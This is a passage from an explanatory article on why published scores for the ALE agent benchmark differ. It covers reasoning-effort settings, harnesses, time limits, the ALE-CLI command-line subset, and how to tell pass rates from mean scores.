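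Switching reasoning off can have a much larger effect. OpenAI reports 50.3% for GPT-5.6 Luna, but Snorkel AI lists a mean score of 26.5 and a pass rate of 5.7% with effort set to "Off". The revised tasks may explain part of the gap, though none of the four agents compared above lost more than 5.2 points. Luna's last place on the leaderboard is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform with reasoning on.

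Some settings also change the structure of the agent. OpenAI's "ultra" setting runs four agents in parallel by default, so using it is more like changing the harness than letting the model think longer. OpenAI's table includes ultra results for other benchmarks but not for ALE.

Time limits probably explain little of the difference between the scores published so far. Google used the same five-hour limit as the ALE team for both of its figures, and timeouts probably lowered the mean score of OpenClaw, the harness that reached the limit most often, by less than half a point. A fixed limit still favors models on fast servers, because they can take more steps in five hours.

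Google also kept its safety filters on. If a filter blocks one of ALE's cybersecurity tasks, the agent loses credit for work it might have completed.

### The command-line subset

Some published scores cover only part of the public set. One such part, ALE-CLI, contains the tasks that run on Linux. Sun and colleagues created it so they could test harnesses without access to a graphical desktop. In the second version of the paper, ALE-CLI has 105 tasks.

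For agents that can attempt both, the ALE-CLI subset is not clearly easier or harder than the full set. In the first version's results, Codex with GPT-5.5 passed 26.4% of ALE-CLI and 26.2% of the full set, while Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 16.5% and 17.1%. The other four harnesses in the comparison also ran Sonnet 4.6 and passed between 9.0% and 13.2% of ALE-CLI.

Similar results for two agents don't make ALE-CLI and full-set scores interchangeable. An agent that is good at typed commands but poor at using windows and menus could score much higher on the ALE-CLI subset than on the full set. LLMReference nevertheless ranks two ALE-CLI scores, 28.5 and 26.3, alongside full-set results.

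Berkeley RDI may have confused the two as well. The newsletter that reported Sol's 30.6% also says that the best ALE agent passes "just 25.2%", compared with 82.0% on Terminal-Bench. Sun and colleagues make the same comparison in the first version of their paper, where 25.2% is Codex's pass rate on ALE-CLI. The text of that version gives 25.2% on 103 tasks, but its results table gives 26.4% on 106.

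### Before comparing two figures

Before treating a gap between two scores as a difference between models, a reader needs to know the measure, the task set, the harness, the effort setting and the time limit. Companies often leave some of these out. The table gives the details behind some of the figures above, as far as OpenAI, Berkeley RDI and LLMReference record them:

| Published figure | Measure | Task set | Harness | Effort |
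|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 53.6 | Mean score | Original | Codex | XHigh |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, 60.0 | Probably mean score | Original | Not stated | Max |
| Gemini 4 Argon, 39.5 | Pass rate | Not stated | ALE-Claw | Not stated |
| Google, November, 75.8 | Mean score | Revised | Antigravity CLI | Not stated |
| Kimi 3.1 Pro, 43.2 | Probably pass rate | Revised | Not stated | Max |

If a company doesn't say whether its score is a pass rate or a mean score, readers can usually tell from the model's leaderboard entry, because the two numbers are far apart. For example, GPT-6.1 Terra has a pass rate of 41.8% and a mean score of 69.8 on the revised set, so the 60.0 that OpenAI reported for it on the original set is almost certainly a mean score.

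The score itself can also help identify which task set was used. Google's 39.5% for Argon matches 60 of the 152 tasks in the original set, after rounding, but doesn't match any whole number of the 122 tasks in the revised set. Google may therefore have used the original set, although an average over several runs on the revised set could give the same figure.

Company and leaderboard scores can agree closely when the main settings match. For example, Moonshot's score of 43.2 for Kimi 3.1 Pro is within 0.2 points of the leaderboard's pass rate for the same model, task set and effort. Comparisons between companies' models are safer when both scores come from the same version of the leaderboard and both models ran in the same harness.
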